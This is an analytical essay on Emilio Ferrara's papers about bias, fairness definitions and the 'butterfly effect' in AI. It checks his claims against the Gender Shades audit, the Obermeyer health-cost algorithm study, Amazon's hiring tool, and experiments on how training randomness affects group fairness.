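# Emilio Ferrara on AI bias, fairness and the "butterfly effect"

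## Ferrara's papers and their definitions of bias and fairness

Machine-learning systems find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use these systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or release from jail. AI fairness researchers study when those decisions leave people worse off because of a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race or gender that should not count against anyone. They also study how to measure and remove that disadvantage.

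Emilio Ferrara is a computer science professor at the University of Southern California (USC), where he directs the HUMANS Lab and studies social bots, influence operations, misinformation, and bias and safety in large language models, according to Tech Policy Press' profile *Emilio Ferrara*. He has a doctorate from the University of Messina in Italy and moved from Indiana University to USC's Information Sciences Institute in 2015, according to USC Viterbi's *Emilio Ferrara Joins ISI* (2015).

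### A survey and an argument

Two of Ferrara's single-author papers matter here. *Fairness and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrara, 2023) surveys the sources of bias, the harm it does and attempts to counter it. Ferrara posted a preprint on 16 April 2023 and a revised version on 7 December. He also submitted the paper to *JMIR Formative Research* in April, but the journal did not publish it. The MDPI journal *Sci* accepted it on 14 December and published it on 26 December 2023, in the volume dated 2024, which is why citations give both years.

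Ferrara (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that small biases or design changes can grow into large and unexpected unfair outcomes. The first preprint dates from 11 July 2023, and three revisions followed. The Elsevier journal *Machine Learning with Applications* published the paper in March 2024. Neither this paper nor Ferrara's survey reports an experiment. To test the butterfly claim, a reader first has to know what Ferrara means by "bias" and "unfair outcomes", which he defines in the survey.

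Ferrara calls the survey a systematic literature review in its abstract, and *Sci* published it under the label "Systematic Review". Reviewers who use this term are expected to report which databases they searched, which search terms they used, and how they decided which papers to include, so that somebody else could repeat the search and find roughly the same papers. Neither the April preprint nor the journal version includes this information, and the journal version goes straight from its introduction to the sources of bias. The abstract that Ferrara submitted to JMIR has a "Methods" entry, but it contains only the phrase "systematic literature review spanning multiple academic disciplines" and a list of topics.

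So the survey is really a narrative review of 57 references, and Ferrara does not say how he chose them. Such reviews are common and often useful, but readers can't assume that this one is complete. Whether a type of bias is on Ferrara's list is also no evidence of how often researchers have found it. Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) are more open about the same limitation in *Bias in AI systems*, a later review of the same field. They explain that their 72 references began as readings for an undergraduate course, and they do not claim systematic coverage.

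The main change Ferrara made between April and December 2023 was to add generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other media). The first abstract covers healthcare, employment, criminal justice and credit scoring, but does not mention generative AI. The December abstract mentions it repeatedly, and Ferrara also added "generative bias" to his list of bias types, bringing the total from six to seven.

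His definitions of fairness did not expand along with it. They all concern decisions about people, and it is hard to see how to apply them to a picture of a chief executive who does not exist. To handle this, Ahmad and colleagues look for a gap between predictions and true outcomes in systems that make decisions, but for a shift in outputs away from a reference distribution in generators. Someone still has to choose that distribution, and most of the ethical judgment goes into that choice.

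### Three sources and seven types of bias

Ferrara defines bias as a systematic error in decision-making that leads to unfair outcomes, and he traces it to three sources. Data bias comes from training data that are unrepresentative, incomplete or wrong. Algorithmic bias comes from biased assumptions or criteria in the algorithm's design. User bias comes from people who, knowingly or not, introduce their own prejudices by supplying biased training data or by how they interact with the system.

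That last clause blurs the scheme, since biased training data from users is also data bias. Ferrara explains algorithmic bias as algorithms having "inherent biases", which nearly repeats the term. An earlier survey from USC's Information Sciences Institute, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), is more precise. It uses the term only for bias that is absent from the input data and added by the algorithm alone. Researchers could try to test for this by training on data without the bias in question and checking whether it appears anyway.

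Ferrara's seven types cut across the three sources:

| Type of bias | What Ferrara means by it | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The training data do not represent the population that the system serves | A face-recognition algorithm that learned mostly from white faces performs poorly on other people |
| Algorithmic | The design gives priority to certain attributes | A hiring algorithm puts weight on age or gender |
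| Representation | A dataset does not accurately represent the population it should model | A medical dataset has too few women, and diagnoses for women are less accurate |
| Confirmation | The system serves to confirm what its makers or users already believed | A tool predicts candidates' success from the hiring manager's prejudices |
| Measurement | Data collection systematically over- or under-represents certain groups | A survey collects more answers from city dwellers than from rural people |
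| Interaction | The system treats people unfairly in its exchanges with them | A chatbot responds differently to men and women |
| Generative | Outputs lean disproportionately on some perspectives in the training data | A text generator that learned mainly from Western authors over-represents Western norms and idioms |

Sampling bias and representation bias are the same thing here. Their examples could be swapped and both rows would still be correct, since the face dataset fails to represent the population and the medical dataset fails to represent the patients. The example in the measurement row, a poll that reaches too few rural people, is also a sampling problem. Generative bias is defined by the kind of system, while most of the other rows are defined by the kind of fault. A text generator with too many Western authors in its training data has the same fault as the face-recognition algorithm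 with too many white faces.

This overlap matters because it hides a different problem. Mehrabi and colleagues use "measurement bias" for problems in how people choose and measure a feature. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and that used prior arrests, including those of friends and family, as proxies (measurable stand-ins) for criminality. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so arrests there are more frequent at the same level of crime. Adding more defendants to the data can't fix this the way adding rural respondents can fix a poll that has too few of them. Ferrara's table uses "measurement" for a sampling problem and has no row for bad proxies, though they are behind some of the best-known cases of unfair AI.

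A second gap is bias in accurate data. Mehrabi and colleagues list "historical bias", which can enter even through perfect sampling because the world itself is unequal. They cite a 2018 image search for women chief executives that returned few women, when women led about 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Ferrara notes that image generators mirror reality when they draw chief executives as men, but he treats the matter as a shortage of diverse training data. Better sampling does not settle whether a system should reproduce an accurate picture of an unequal world, which is a question about values.

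### Group, individual and counterfactual fairness

Ferrara's basic definition of fairness is "the absence of bias or discrimination" in AI systems. He sorts the more specific definitions in the literature into group fairness, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. He also mentions procedural fairness (a fair and transparent process) and causal fairness (no perpetuation of historical inequalities), but does not develop either.

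Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that deleting the protected attribute from the data does not ensure fairness, because a model can usually predict the attribute from other features. Group fairness measures therefore compare statistics about the model's results across groups. Ferrara describes these measures only in words; the formulas below follow Hardt and colleagues. Let A be the protected attribute, with groups 0 and 1. Let Y be the true outcome, with Y = 1 for a person who merits the favourable decision, for instance because they will repay a loan. Let Ŷ be the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for acceptance.

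- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1). People who merit the favourable decision receive it at the same rate in both groups. This rate is the true positive rate.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and for y = 1. The true positive rates match, and so do the false positive rates, which are the rates at which people who do not merit the favourable decision receive it anyway.

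Equal opportunity is thus one of the two requirements of equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues introduce it as a relaxation of the full condition. People who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one in every group, but the condition doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. Because it is weaker, the lender typically loses less accuracy by meeting it.

The survey never correctly defines equal opportunity. Ferrara defines it as equality of both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which is equalized odds. The mistake appears in both the April preprint and the journal version, in the text and in a table. In a passage on methods for adjusting a model's decisions, he describes equalized odds as an equal distribution of false positives and false negatives across groups. If this means equal rates, it is the same condition he calls equal opportunity,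 because the false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.

The journal version of Ferrara's paper cites the wrong sources for equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. The April preprint credits equal opportunity to Hardt and colleagues, and counterfactual fairness to a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues, but its reference list includes neither work. In the journal version, the corresponding citations lead to a 2020 paper on balancing classes in data, which Ferrara wrote with two co-authors, and to an article on counterfactual *explanations*, a different subject. The most likely explanation is a mistake in converting author names into reference numbers. Readers can find the definitions in the original papers by Hardt and Kusner and their colleagues.

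Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, whatever group they belong to. The idea comes from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who measure how similar two people are for the task at hand and require that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. The difficulty is in choosing the measure. For example, it is unclear whether two applicants with equal incomes are similar if one of them supports four relatives. Hardt and colleagues accept that fairness has to depend on the task, but point out that a suitable measure can be hard to find in practice. Their own definitions avoid this problem by using the true outcome Y.

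Ferrara describes counterfactual fairness as the system making the same decision about a person regardless of group membership, "even if their attributes had been different". Taken literally, this is far too strong, because income and repayment history are also attributes, and a lender should take changes in those into account. Ahmad and colleagues more carefully ask whether the decision would change if only the protected attribute changed. Their test still requires assumptions about causes. If a woman applying for a loan had been a man, her career might also have gone differently, and someone must decide whether to include those differences in the hypothetical.

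The group measures, by contrast, are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning they depend only on the joint statistics of decision, outcome and protected attribute. An outside auditor with those three columns of data can compute them without seeing the model. But very different situations can produce identical columns. Hardt and colleagues show that no oblivious test can distinguish certain causal structures, even where people's intuitions about the fairness of each would differ.

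### A worked example

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. Of these, 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan. The middle column shows group B under the lender's first rule, and the last column shows group B under a second rule that approves eight more unqualified applicants.

| | Group A | Group B, first rule | Group B, second rule |
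|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who get the loan | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants who get the loan | 10 of 50 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All applicants who get the loan | 50 of 100 (50%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Under the first rule, equal opportunity holds because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance in either group. Equalized odds fails because unqualified applicants do twice as well in group A. Demographic parity fails by a wide margin. An auditor using the survey's definition would wrongly report a breach of equal opportunity here.

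Under the second rule the false positive rates also match, so equalized odds holds. Parity still fails, at 50% against 32%, and the lender makes eight more bad loans. Turning away five of the ten unqualified applicants in group A would satisfy equalized odds equally well, by bringing both false positive rates to 10%, and would remove five bad loans instead of adding eight.

The second rule also makes a loan approval a less reliable sign that a borrower in group B is qualified. The share of people getting loans who are qualified drops from 67% under the first rule to 50% under the second in group B, compared with 80% in group A. Hardt and colleagues concede the general point, citing a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a risk score calibrated within each group (the same score goes with the same chance of repayment) will in general violate equalized odds.

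The same numbers show why Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would lend to 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. It would fail parity, though it would pass both of the other tests. A lender that accepted the 50 qualified applicants in group A and 50 unqualified ones in group B would satisfy parity while refusing every qualified person in group B. Hardt and colleagues add that this can happen without malice, when a lender has too little data on one group to tell which applicants would repay.

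Parity may still be useful, though, because the other two measures require knowing who is qualified, which the example assumed. In real data, Y is a record that some institution made. If it records arrests instead of crimes, or a manager's ratings instead of the quality of the work, then equal opportunity is measured against a skewed record. Parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use Y.

### Bias as a technical matter

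Ferrara devotes a subsection to the difference between bias and fairness. He writes that bias can be unintentional, while fairness is a deliberate goal. He adds that one can view bias as a technical issue and fairness as a social and ethical one.

His own definition of bias does not allow this. If bias is a systematic error that leads to *unfair* outcomes, then we must settle the social question of what is unfair before we can tell whether an error is a bias. Defining fairness as the absence of bias then makes the definitions circular. He also holds that bias can favour or harm a group while fairness concerns only the harm, yet a few lines earlier he defines fairness as the absence of discrimination "or favoritism". Where loans or jobs are scarce, favouring one group harms another anyway.

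In the same subsection, Ferrara also uses a technical notion of bias, meaning a systematic deviation of an algorithm's output from the true value. This definition doesn't include unfairness, and it can lead to the opposite conclusion from the social notion. Under the first rule above, the lender accepts 50 people in group A, where 50 are qualified, and 24 in group B, where 20 are qualified. The rule is neutral towards group A and slightly generous to group B when measured against the true values, but it puts group B at a heavy disadvantage when measured by demographic parity. Whether the rule is biased against group B therefore depends on which standard is used.

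Ahmad and colleagues openly accept this dependence, and count a system as biased if at least one widely accepted fairness metric shows a disparity for some protected attribute. This definition is at least usable, but it is so broad that if demographic parity is among the accepted metrics, even the lender with perfect foresight counts as biased.

The choice between the two notions of bias affects which parts of the butterfly claim need evidence. Ferrara's main definition of bias already includes leading to unfair outcomes, so evidence can bear only on the rest of the claim, that a *small* bias can produce a *large* and *unexpected* unfairness. On the technical notion, evidence is also needed to show that deviation leads to unfairness.

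Ahmad and colleagues cite the survey in their introduction to support the claim that addressing bias is increasingly urgent. For their own analysis, they use formal metrics and a different classification with four families of bias: historical or representational, selection or measurement, algorithmic or optimization, and feedback or emergent.

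## The claim that small biases can cause large unfairness

Ferrara takes the idea of a butterfly effect from chaos theory, the study of systems that follow fixed rules and still behave unpredictably. In the abstract of the published butterfly paper, Ferrara writes that "seemingly minor changes can lead to significant, unpredictable outcomes in complex systems", and that the results often fall hardest on marginalized groups. He lists six factors that can contribute to this in AI:

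- High-dimensional inputs: a model may take in thousands of measurements about each person, which leaves many places where a small change could matter.
- Nonlinearity: a model's output does not change in proportion to its input, so the same small change can do nothing in one case and a lot in another.
- Feedback loops: a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.
- Compounding components: one part of a system works on the output of another, so errors can build up along the chain.
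- Local minima and distribution shift: training can stop at a setting that no small adjustment improves, even though better settings exist elsewhere (a local minimum), and the data a model meets in use can differ from its training data (distribution shift).
- Adversarial attacks: someone deliberately alters an input to make the system fail.

Only some of these have much to do with chaos, and it helps to see what Lorenz found before deciding which.

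### Sensitive dependence and ordinary growth

Edward Lorenz was an American meteorologist who ran simple weather simulations on early computers. In the 1960s, he restarted one from partway through and typed in 0.506 where the computer had been using 0.506127, as Haghani (2025) recounts in *The butterfly effect*. After about two months of simulated weather, the new run no longer matched the old one. The equations contained no randomness, so the missing digits caused the whole difference.

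Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. If d(0) is a tiny gap between two copies of a system at the start, and d(t) is the gap at time t, then

|d(t)| ≈ |d(0)|e^(λt), with λ > 0.

The number λ sets how fast the gap grows. The approximation holds only while the gap is small compared with the range of states the system can reach.

A rule as simple as repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x) can produce this. If two values of x start 0.0000001 apart, the gap between them grows by a factor of about two per step on average (λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69). After about 23 steps the gap is of order one, which is as large as the range allows. By then, you can infer almost nothing about one value from the other.

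The same rule also makes the direction of the difference unpredictable. If the copies are at x and y, the next gap is the current gap multiplied by 4(1−x−y). That multiplier is positive when both numbers are below one half and negative when both are above it, so which copy is larger keeps changing. You would need to know the starting values to about seven decimal places to predict which will be larger after 23 steps.

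Lorenz (1972) made a similar point about weather in *Predictability*, the talk that made the butterfly famous. He observed that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a tornado, so can all of its earlier and later flaps. He added that a flap can equally well prevent a tornado, and proposed that over the years such tiny disturbances do not change how often severe weather occurs.

A bias can also simply grow. Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups start 1 percentage point apart, and the gap widens by 20% each time the lender retrains its model on its own past decisions. After ten rounds the gap is about 6.2 points. This growth is also exponential, and the formula above fits it with λ at about 0.18. As John D. Cook points out in his blog post *The original butterfly effect*, even linear equations can have solutions that start out almost identical and end up far apart. But in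 the lender's case, the group that starts behind stays behind, and anyone who measures the gap twice can see where it is heading.

### Three readings of the claim

"Small biases can cause large unfairness" could therefore mean at least three things.

- Unpredictable sensitivity: a tiny change has large effects, and nobody can tell beforehand whom it will hurt.
- Foreseeable amplification: an existing bias grows, in a direction that people could have predicted.
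- A consequential design choice: one ordinary decision, such as what quantity a model should predict, has a large effect directly, without any process of growth.

Ferrara moves between sensitivity and amplification without saying so. The word "unpredictable" and the borrowing from Lorenz concern sensitivity. So does the point about local minima, if small differences in training lead to models that treat people differently. But the same abstract says that the butterfly effect can "magnify biases in data or algorithms" and "intensify feedback loops". Magnifying a bias preserves its direction, so this is amplification. Compounding errors across components could be either, depending on whether the errors push in the same direction. Distribution shift doesn't have to involve a small change. A hospital that trains a model on adults and uses it on children has made a large change, so poor results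 would be unsurprising.

The differences matter because evidence for one reading gives little support to the others. A feedback loop that steadily widens a known gap is no reason to think that a random tweak to a model could open a new one. The practical advice also differs. A developer worried about amplification should look for existing gaps early, but one worried about sensitivity can't know where to look and has to measure the results of many slightly different versions of the model.

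### The argument and its weak steps

Ferrara does not set out his argument in numbered steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. AI systems are nonlinear and interconnected.
2. Such systems can turn small changes into large ones.
3. The large changes can fall unequally on different groups.
4. So developers should scrutinize every change to a system or its data.

Step 1 is true of most modern systems, but it is less relevant than it looks because large unfairness doesn't require nonlinearity. A lender that scores applicants with a plain weighted sum can treat a group very badly if the weights come from skewed records. Ferrara could reply that he is describing something that makes the problem worse, which need not be its only cause.

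Step 2 relies on the analogy with chaos, and nonlinearity alone does not support that analogy. If the 4 in the rule above is replaced with a 2, x becomes 2x(1−x). The rule is still nonlinear, but two copies that start at 0.1 and 0.2 are less than 0.001 apart after five steps, because both are approaching 0.5. Haghani lists the belief that every small action has massive consequences as a common misunderstanding of Lorenz, and notes that small changes usually have small effects in systems that are not chaotic.

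Selz and Craig found that small disturbances grew much more slowly in AI weather models than they do in the real atmosphere, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. So even a nonlinear network that has learned to imitate the weather, the standard example of a chaotic system, may be far less sensitive to small changes than the weather itself. And most systems in the fairness literature calculate one score from one application and then stop, so unlike a forecast, they have no long series of steps over which a gap could keep doubling.

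The best reply is that step 2 is only a claim about what can happen, and that decisions usually involve a cutoff. If a lender approves everyone who scores 600 or more, a change that moves an applicant from 600 to 599 turns an approval into a refusal, so a small change can have a large effect on a person. But it has a large effect on a group only if many members score just above the cutoff and the change lowers their scores. This can happen, but a developer could check for it by looking at how the scores are distributed.

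A more basic problem is that Ferrara never defines or measures "small", so a reader can't tell whether a given case supports the claim. Ferrara also writes that larger biases may matter less. This makes the claim very hard to refute, because a small bias with a large effect confirms it, a small bias with no effect is compatible with "can", and a large bias with little effect also fits. A defender could reply that in a complex system, the size of a cause is a poor guide to the size of its effect. That version is at least testable. A researcher could decide beforehand on the size of the change (say, 1% of the training records) and what would count as a large gap between groups, then count how often such a change produces such a gap.

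Step 3 conflicts with Lorenz's account, in which a disturbance is as likely to prevent a tornado as to cause one and doesn't change how often tornadoes occur in the long run. By analogy, tiny changes in an AI system would alter which people get a bad decision but leave the rate for each group about the same. Most measures of group fairness compare those rates. A disadvantage that keeps falling on the same group needs a cause that consistently works against it, such as skewed data or a bad proxy, so it is not a butterfly effect in Lorenz's sense.

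But an employer or hospital typically uses one model, not the average of many, so the chance differences in that model don't cancel out. Those differences are also larger in small groups. Suppose a change gives each person an independent 10% chance of a different decision. The share of people affected would typically differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points in a group of 100, but by only 0.3 points in a group of 10,000. Real models don't alter decisions independently for each person, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show how a cause that favors no group could still affect minorities more unevenly, and experiments on randomness in training can test whether it does.

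Ferrara concludes that it is "imperative" to scrutinize "any modifications in algorithms or data inputs" (step 4). If every change could matter equally, this doesn't help a team with limited time decide what to check first. And if the effects are unpredictable, studying the change will not reveal them. Still, a developer can compare error rates by group after each change, often automatically, without predicting anything. This modest version of step 4 is sound and does not depend on chaos theory.

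### Gender Shades and skewed face data

Ferrara offers three documented cases. The best known is an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. (This is a different task from face recognition, which tries to establish who the person is.) Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These were the error rates:

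| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The unfairness is certainly large, but it is a butterfly effect only if a small imbalance produced it, and the study does not show that. The companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru did examine two public collections of faces that researchers used for testing, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. In the first, lighter-skinned men outnumbered darker-skinned women by more than 13 to 1. If the companies' training data was even roughly similar, the imbalance was not small.

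The study also did not establish the cause of the gap. To check whether poorer photographs from some countries explained it, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the images were consistent and the range of skin types was wide. Microsoft's product still misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women there and made no mistakes on anyone else, so photo quality probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But they suggest that skin colour may not be fully responsible either, since it may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

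The result was predictable. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study that had already found face recognition systems to be less accurate for women and for Black people. The result may still have been unexpected in the sense that nobody at the companies had checked, and the overall accuracy of between 87.9% and 93.7% hides the problem. If skewed data caused the gap, the case is consistent with foreseeable amplification.

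Ferrara's survey wrongly credits Buolamwini and Gebru with demonstrating that oversampling darker-skinned people (including more of them, or repeating their images, in the training data) made facial recognition more accurate for them. Buolamwini and Gebru trained no models. They built a balanced set of photographs to test finished products, and left better training data to future work. The claim that oversampling works may well be true, but their paper doesn't provide evidence for it.

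### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems use software to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that one widely used program treated Black patients unfairly. Its developers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs, but trained it to predict the following year's health costs.

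Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They attribute this difference to barriers to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients. The program therefore underestimated Black patients' need even when it predicted their costs accurately. Among patients with scores at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap in health, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

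The researchers then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

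This is Ferrara's strongest case, and it fits the reading in which the small bias is a consequential design choice. Changing the target takes little work, cost was the standard target across the industry, and the program passed the usual accuracy checks. The manufacturer seems not to have noticed the problem until the researchers pointed it out. But the choice was small only in that it was easy to make. Obermeyer and colleagues call the target "perhaps the single most important decision" in building such a program. The effect was also direct, with no loop or chain of components to amplify it. And it was foreseeable, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

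In the survey, Ferrara gets this case backwards. He writes that the system predicted mortality and gave *higher* risk scores to African-American patients with the same health status, which could lead to their being denied care. The system actually predicted costs, and since equally sick Black patients cost less, they tended to get *lower* scores. A higher score would have helped them, because patients got into the programme by scoring high. Before adjusting for health, Black patients' average score was slightly higher (the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients), but they were also considerably sicker, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses on average against 1.2. In the butterfly paper, Ferrara correctly says that the scores were lower.

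### Amazon's recruiting tool

The third case is a Reuters report, Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models to rate job applicants and trained them on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The models learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017.

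Here too, the starting bias was large and its direction was easy to foresee. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool which looks for résumés like those of past hires is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. Foreseeable amplification is the closest fit, but the models may have copied the bias without enlarging it, since Dastin gives no figures showing whether they favored men more strongly than the data already did.

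The size of the harm is also unknown. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and returned results "almost at random", which sounds more like chaos. But they blamed poor data, and nothing in Dastin's report links the problem to a small change in the models or their inputs.

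Ferrara's section on large language models describes only what could happen and reports no incident or measurement, so it doesn't add a fourth case. None of his documented examples therefore shows unpredictable sensitivity, the original meaning of "butterfly effect".

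## Experiments on small changes and unequal outcomes

To find out whether a tiny change can open or widen a gap between groups, researchers have to make such a change deliberately and measure the effect. The easiest thing to change is the randomness in training. Training a neural network, a model made of many adjustable numbers called weights, involves random choices unrelated to the task, which are determined by a starting number called a seed. Changing the seed and training again produces a second model from the same data and training procedure.

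### Data order and the gap between women and men

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) separately varied a neural network's random initial weights and the random order of its training examples, which changed on every pass through the data (an epoch). Their main task was to predict from ten census features whether a Californian earned more than $50,000, using records of 195,665 people. The network was small, with a single hidden layer of 64 units, and they trained it for 300 epochs.

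They measured unfairness between women (w) and men (m) by average odds, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates:

½ ( |TPR_w − TPR_m| + |FPR_w − FPR_m| )

This measure is zero when equalized odds holds. They measured overall performance with the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the high earners and wrongly labels few other people as high earners.

Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with both the initial weights and the data order varying, 50 with only the initial weights varying, and 50 with only the data order varying. Varying the data order alone spread the fairness results as widely as varying both, while varying the initial weights alone had much less effect. Their plots show average odds on a scale from 6% to 9%, but F1 only from 79% to 79.8%. So two networks with nearly the same F1 could differ in average odds by up to about three percentage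 points.

They also tracked fairness from epoch 100 to epoch 300 and calculated its correlation between pairs of runs. A correlation of 1 means that fairness moved in step in the two runs, and 0 means no relationship.

| Task and fairness measure | Same data order, different initial weights | Same initial weights, different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Income, average odds | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Income, equal opportunity | 0.94 | 0.05 |
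| Income, demographic parity | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Employment, average odds | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Smiling in celebrity photos, average odds | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The swings arise because individual predictions kept changing after epoch 100, even though overall performance was flat, and average odds could jump from one epoch to the next. Training one network for 3,000 epochs did not stop this. High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. The training data contains fewer examples of these women and the network's predictions for them are less certain, so the most recent training examples can change those predictions.

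This experiment measured fairness directly, and it is the closest match so far to unpredictable sensitivity. The order of the records contains no information about women or men, and nobody could predict its effect. The swings also persisted under three methods meant to reduce bias (reweighing, an equalized-odds loss and FairBatch).

But average odds never came near zero in the plotted runs. Chance changed the size of the disparity, but every run had one, and in ordinary training it disadvantaged the under-represented group. A three-point swing is also small next to the 34-point gap that Buolamwini and Gebru found in IBM's product. Ganesh (2023) acknowledges in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that the work covers only smaller networks, and that the effect may be weaker with the gentler training settings developers use for very large ones.

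### Stable accuracy, unstable decisions

In *Calibrated Chaos*, Jordan (2023) studied only accuracy and reached a more reassuring conclusion. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of four training lengths. With the longest training, 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. The best network scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

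Jordan then split the test images in half to check whether the lucky networks were really better. The networks that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Most of their advantage came from which images happened to be in the test set.

To estimate the real differences, Jordan derived a formula. Let n be the number of test cases, err_S a network's error rate on the test set, and err_i its error on case i (1 if wrong, 0 if right). The variance in true error rate between runs is estimated by

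n/(n−1) × [ Var(err_S) − (1/n²) Σ Var(err_i) ].

The subtracted term is the variance expected if a network's mistakes on different cases were independent. The remainder reflects some networks being better or worse than others on cases in general.

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 0.033 points |
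| ImageNet, a larger photo collection | 0.118 points | 0.034 points |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| Fine-tuning BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

BERT is a language model, and fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task (here, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases). The larger version of BERT was unstable, and there were real differences in quality between its runs. Distribution shift had a similar but smaller effect. When Jordan tested the ImageNet networks on sketches instead of photographs, the underlying standard deviation rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points.

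Jordan also multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the altered network and an otherwise identical one disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, while two networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Changing a single weight therefore altered almost as many predictions as starting over with new seeds, but the total number of mistakes hardly changed, like the frequency of tornadoes in Lorenz's account. This matters little for sorting photographs, but if the images were loan applicants, about one in twenty would get a different answer from a second, equally accurate model.

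Ferrara cites the first version of this paper, subtitled "Variance Between Runs of Neural Network Training is Harmless and Inevitable", to support the factor he calls local minima and distribution shifts. The paper argues that the variation is mostly harmless, but Jordan's results support part of Ferrara's claim. Training is extremely sensitive to its starting point, and runs differ more on shifted data. However, Jordan measured no protected groups, so the paper is not evidence about fairness. It also doesn't show networks getting stuck at poor solutions, since fully trained networks performed almost equally well on the standard tasks.

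### How both results can hold

The swings in fairness that Ganesh found are compatible with the stable accuracy that Jordan found, because gains for one group can offset losses for another. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate on both 900 men and 100 women, or 100 errors in total. A second run makes four more errors on the women and four fewer on the men. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but the error rates are now 14% for women and about 9.6% for men.

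Part of any measured swing in fairness may also come from having too few people in the test set. For decisions with two possible answers, Jordan proves that the variance on a test set of n cases is about err/(2n), where err is the average error rate. This holds if the networks barely differ in true quality and are calibrated as a collective, meaning that when 30% of them label certain cases positive, about 30% of those cases are positive. Jordan did not test whether the formula also holds within a group. If it does, then at a 20% error rate the standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points for a group of 10,000 people and 1.4 for a group of 500.

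It is unlikely to fully explain Ganesh's result. Ganesh and colleagues took the training batches that had produced the best and worst fairness on a separate validation set, and briefly continued training 1,000 saved networks with different histories on them. On the test set, the networks moved towards low or high average odds depending on which batches they had just been trained on. The effect of a lucky batch order therefore carried over to new people, unlike the effect of Jordan's lucky seeds, which did not carry over to new images.

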